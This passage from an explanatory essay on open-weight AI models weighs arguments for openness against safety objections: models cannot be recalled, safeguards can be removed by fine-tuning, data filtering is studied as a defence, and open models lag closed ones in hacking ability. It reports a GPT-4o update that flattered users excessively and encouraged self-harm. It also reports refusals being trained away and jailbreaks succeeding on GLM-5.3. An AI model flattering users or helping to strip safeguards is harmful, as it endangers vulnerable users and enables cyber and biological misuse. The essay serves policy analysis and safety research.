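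The institute promised to release training data and code as well as weights. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), a Reuters report, contrasts the release with those of some Chinese developers, who publish weights but explain little about how they made them. In *K2 Horizon*, Cornelißen (2026) reports trying the links the next day and being unable to download the training data. The data was public by November, according to the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which lists 21.6 terabytes of it, along with 380 intermediate versions of the models and 17 collections of code. For the later stages of training, the team published the software that produces the data. K2 Horizon appears to meet the strict definition of open-source AI that the Falcon models did not meet.

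Few people can use all of this. On a steady connection of 100 megabits a second, the 7B model takes less than half an hour to download, but the training data takes 20 days. Retraining the largest model would require a computing cluster that most countries do not have. Language is also a limit. Cornelißen found that the models' description pages listed only English, plus Chinese for the smallest, and did not list Arabic even though the models came from Abu Dhabi.

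Open models have spread control over existing models widely, and K2 Horizon also lets a researcher on a modest budget study how its smaller versions learned. Control over new models is still concentrated, and some of it has moved from American companies to Chinese and Emirati institutions. A ministry in Nairobi or Manila has no say in what Moonshot, Amazon or MBZUAI builds next, but it has more suppliers to choose from than in 2023.

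## How does her case stand against the safety objections to open weights?

When TII released Falcon 40B in May 2023, Google and OpenAI were keeping their best models closed, partly because they feared misuse. According to Warner, supporters of open models complained that this unfairly held back innovation.

Two weeks before the Falcon launch, The National's *AI* quoted Aaron Mulgrew of the cybersecurity firm Forcepoint, who expected attackers to use language models to find flaws in software. GPT-4 was the strongest model available, and OpenAI could limit who used it and what it answered. Mulgrew thought open models would eventually catch up and that this would be "a dangerous time". Ray Johnson, TII's chief executive, said in the same article that ethical guidelines and regulation were becoming urgent.

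Later that year, Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that openness had usually done more good than harm in software, but that the risks could outweigh the benefits for some very capable models expected soon. Their argument was about future models, so a reader could accept it and still approve of Falcon.

### No way to recall a model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this reversal with the case of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way because it published the model's weights in August 2025. People download gpt-oss-120b more than three million times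 a month, and removing the official copy would not affect the copies they already have. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a paper on safer training data, begins with the same warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, to which experts from 30 countries contributed.

Permanence is also one of the main attractions of open models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists as one benefit of open models that no provider can change or withdraw them once people are using them. A foreign company or government also cannot cut off a hospital that relies on one, which is a good reason to think open weights make power over AI less concentrated.

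Another reply is that open weights let more people look for faults. Casper and colleagues note that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety work on a system close to the best of its day. This example fits Almazrouei's argument about transparency well. But a fix reaches only the next version, so it would be better to give researchers the weights of a potentially dangerous model before the public gets them.

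### Removable safeguards

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, and can also filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and ban accounts. Someone who holds the weights can leave out the filters and train the refusals away, and the developer will not see what they do next. According to Casper and colleagues, people have altered thousands of open text models in this way. Some of the harm is well established. Altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images.

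*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, points out that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. For example, a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own records might weaken the safeguards without noticing.

Some developers add few safeguards to begin with. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave it hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic tested its successor, GLM-5.3, and found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Anthropic's own Claude models (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026,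 *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic sells a closed rival, so it has an interest in this comparison. But AISI, which has no model to sell, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The most promising technical reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, about the size of Falcon 7B. They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list linked to hazardous biology, which was about 8 per cent of the main collection. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering with both the list and the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for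 training.

The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still did poorly on questions about hazardous biology, but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

A filtered model could still use the information when the researchers gave it a relevant passage, and none of their defences held when they also retrained the model. They point out that a person who can find such a passage may not need the model's help. Their tests were quizzes about related facts, so they could not show whether anyone would get closer to making a weapon.

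OpenAI had less success with a weaker version of the idea. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, and the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar one trained without the cut. The two results are compatible, because halving the text on a topic is much milder than removing it.

Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders rely on much the same knowledge. A model that has never learned how software fails would be of little use to a security team.

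### Marginal risk

Capable models can help attackers. The marginal risk of releasing one is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, including search engines, textbooks and other models. A dangerous model can therefore have a low marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already available.

OpenAI used this idea when it decided whether to publish gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking contests. They compared these versions with three Chinese open models and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold.

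The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1. The hacking version did worse than o3, and no model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology, and it published the weights.

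OpenAI was judging its own product, but the comparison was fairly cautious. Wallace and colleagues gave the Chinese models no harmful training, so those models' real worst case was probably closer to that of gpt-oss than the scores suggest. But test scores don't cover everything that matters to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to run.

Relying on marginal risk has a deeper problem. Suppose five developers each release a model slightly stronger than the one before. Each can truthfully say that its release added little risk, yet the fifth model may be far more dangerous than anything available at the start. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and conclude that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

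### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026, AISI published a comparison of open and closed models' hacking ability. It used 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, and longer attacks on simulated networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, AISI looked for the earlier closed model that did about as well. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

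| Test | Open model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later and longer estimate makes a steady trend doubtful, though the two groups used different tests. AISI also regards its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has fewer network results. The test networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

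The lag matters because it gives defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which the same researchers say has strong abilities of this kind. Defenders had a head start of about five months, and they will have a similar one next time only if the lag stays the same.

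Even a long lag doesn't help if fixes don't reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the delay between the day Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix and the day Firefox users receive it. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to visit a malicious website. The experiment suggests that software companies need to ship fixes faster, whatever happens to open models.

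It is harder to say how much harm open models have caused in practice. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could misuse GLM-5.2. Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. A run of serious software flaws then came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his claim but says he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and he distinguishes between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure going down. The distinction is useful, although the extra work for companies can also be very expensive.

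Open models also help defenders. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that attackers could now privately use models nearly as good as the best, while most defenders had no access to Mythos. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, doubts that restricting one closed model achieves much. Both were writing about GLM-5.2, which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Their argument was premature in June but has been more convincing since GLM-5.3.

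Low prices help both defenders and attackers. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hospital with one security engineer could afford the cheap models, and so could a small criminal gang. But the gang has an easier task, because it needs only one flaw that works and the hospital has to find and fix many.

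### Proposals for graded release

Developers have options between publishing a model at once and keeping it closed for good. CFG proposes that they test what a model can do in specific threat scenarios and open it only as far as the evidence shows they can manage the risks. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods until formal standards exist. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers start with limited access, so they can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans before publishing the weights.

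Z.ai did a brief version of this with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that only selected security partners would have access at first, under controlled conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. It used the MIT licence, which, unlike Falcon 180B's, does not restrict how people use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models.

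Two weeks is not long for partners to find flaws, let alone fix them. The evaluation also did not lead to strong safeguards, judging by Anthropic's tests the following month. Graded release doesn't mean much unless the developer is willing to keep the weights closed if the results are bad.

One developer's caution also does not stop others from releasing their models. In 2025, CFG found no common standard for deciding when to open a model, and observed that one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. A company that waits may lose users without making anyone safer, because its rival's model is already on the internet. Governments could agree on thresholds, but the agreement would have to include China, where the leading open models now come from.

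### What her arguments answer

Almazrouei's argument for transparency partly answers the safety case against open weights, since some of AISI's own safety research depends on them. Her argument for access also applies to cybersecurity defenders who are too small or too far away to join an American company's partner programme. She did not make that point herself, and did not discuss cybersecurity in her reported remarks on open models.

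They do not discuss recall or the removal of safeguards either. Neither her call for responsible development nor TII's terms of use would stop people who intend harm.

These gaps probably mattered little for Falcon. When TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023, GPT-4 was stronger and anyone could already download Llama 2, so the marginal risk of Falcon 180B was likely small. This judgement is based on the other models available at the time, not on tests like those OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss.

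The same defence does not work for the strongest open models of 2026. GLM-5.3 can do things that no public model, open or closed, could do a year earlier, and attackers have access to it along with the developers Almazrouei had in mind. Because open models now lag only a little behind closed ones, they are more useful to a ministry or a start-up, but they also bring dangerous abilities to everyone sooner.

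Most of the uses she described do not need a model this strong. A health charity's text-message service or an engineering tool can run on a much weaker model, so a rule that held back only models with dangerous test results would barely weaken her case. Drug discovery, her example at CogX, is harder to defend because the virology that helps a researcher design a treatment overlaps with the material O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. A developer might have to choose between an open model with less knowledge of biology and a restricted one with more.

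Abu Dhabi's largest AI company still wants the most capable models to be open. When G42 joined an alliance for open AI started by Nvidia, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential", as Combs (2026) reports in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*. Almazrouei's position is less clear. Her condition of responsible development would fit a system of graded release, and tested thresholds would define that condition more precisely, but she has not said publicly whether she would accept them.
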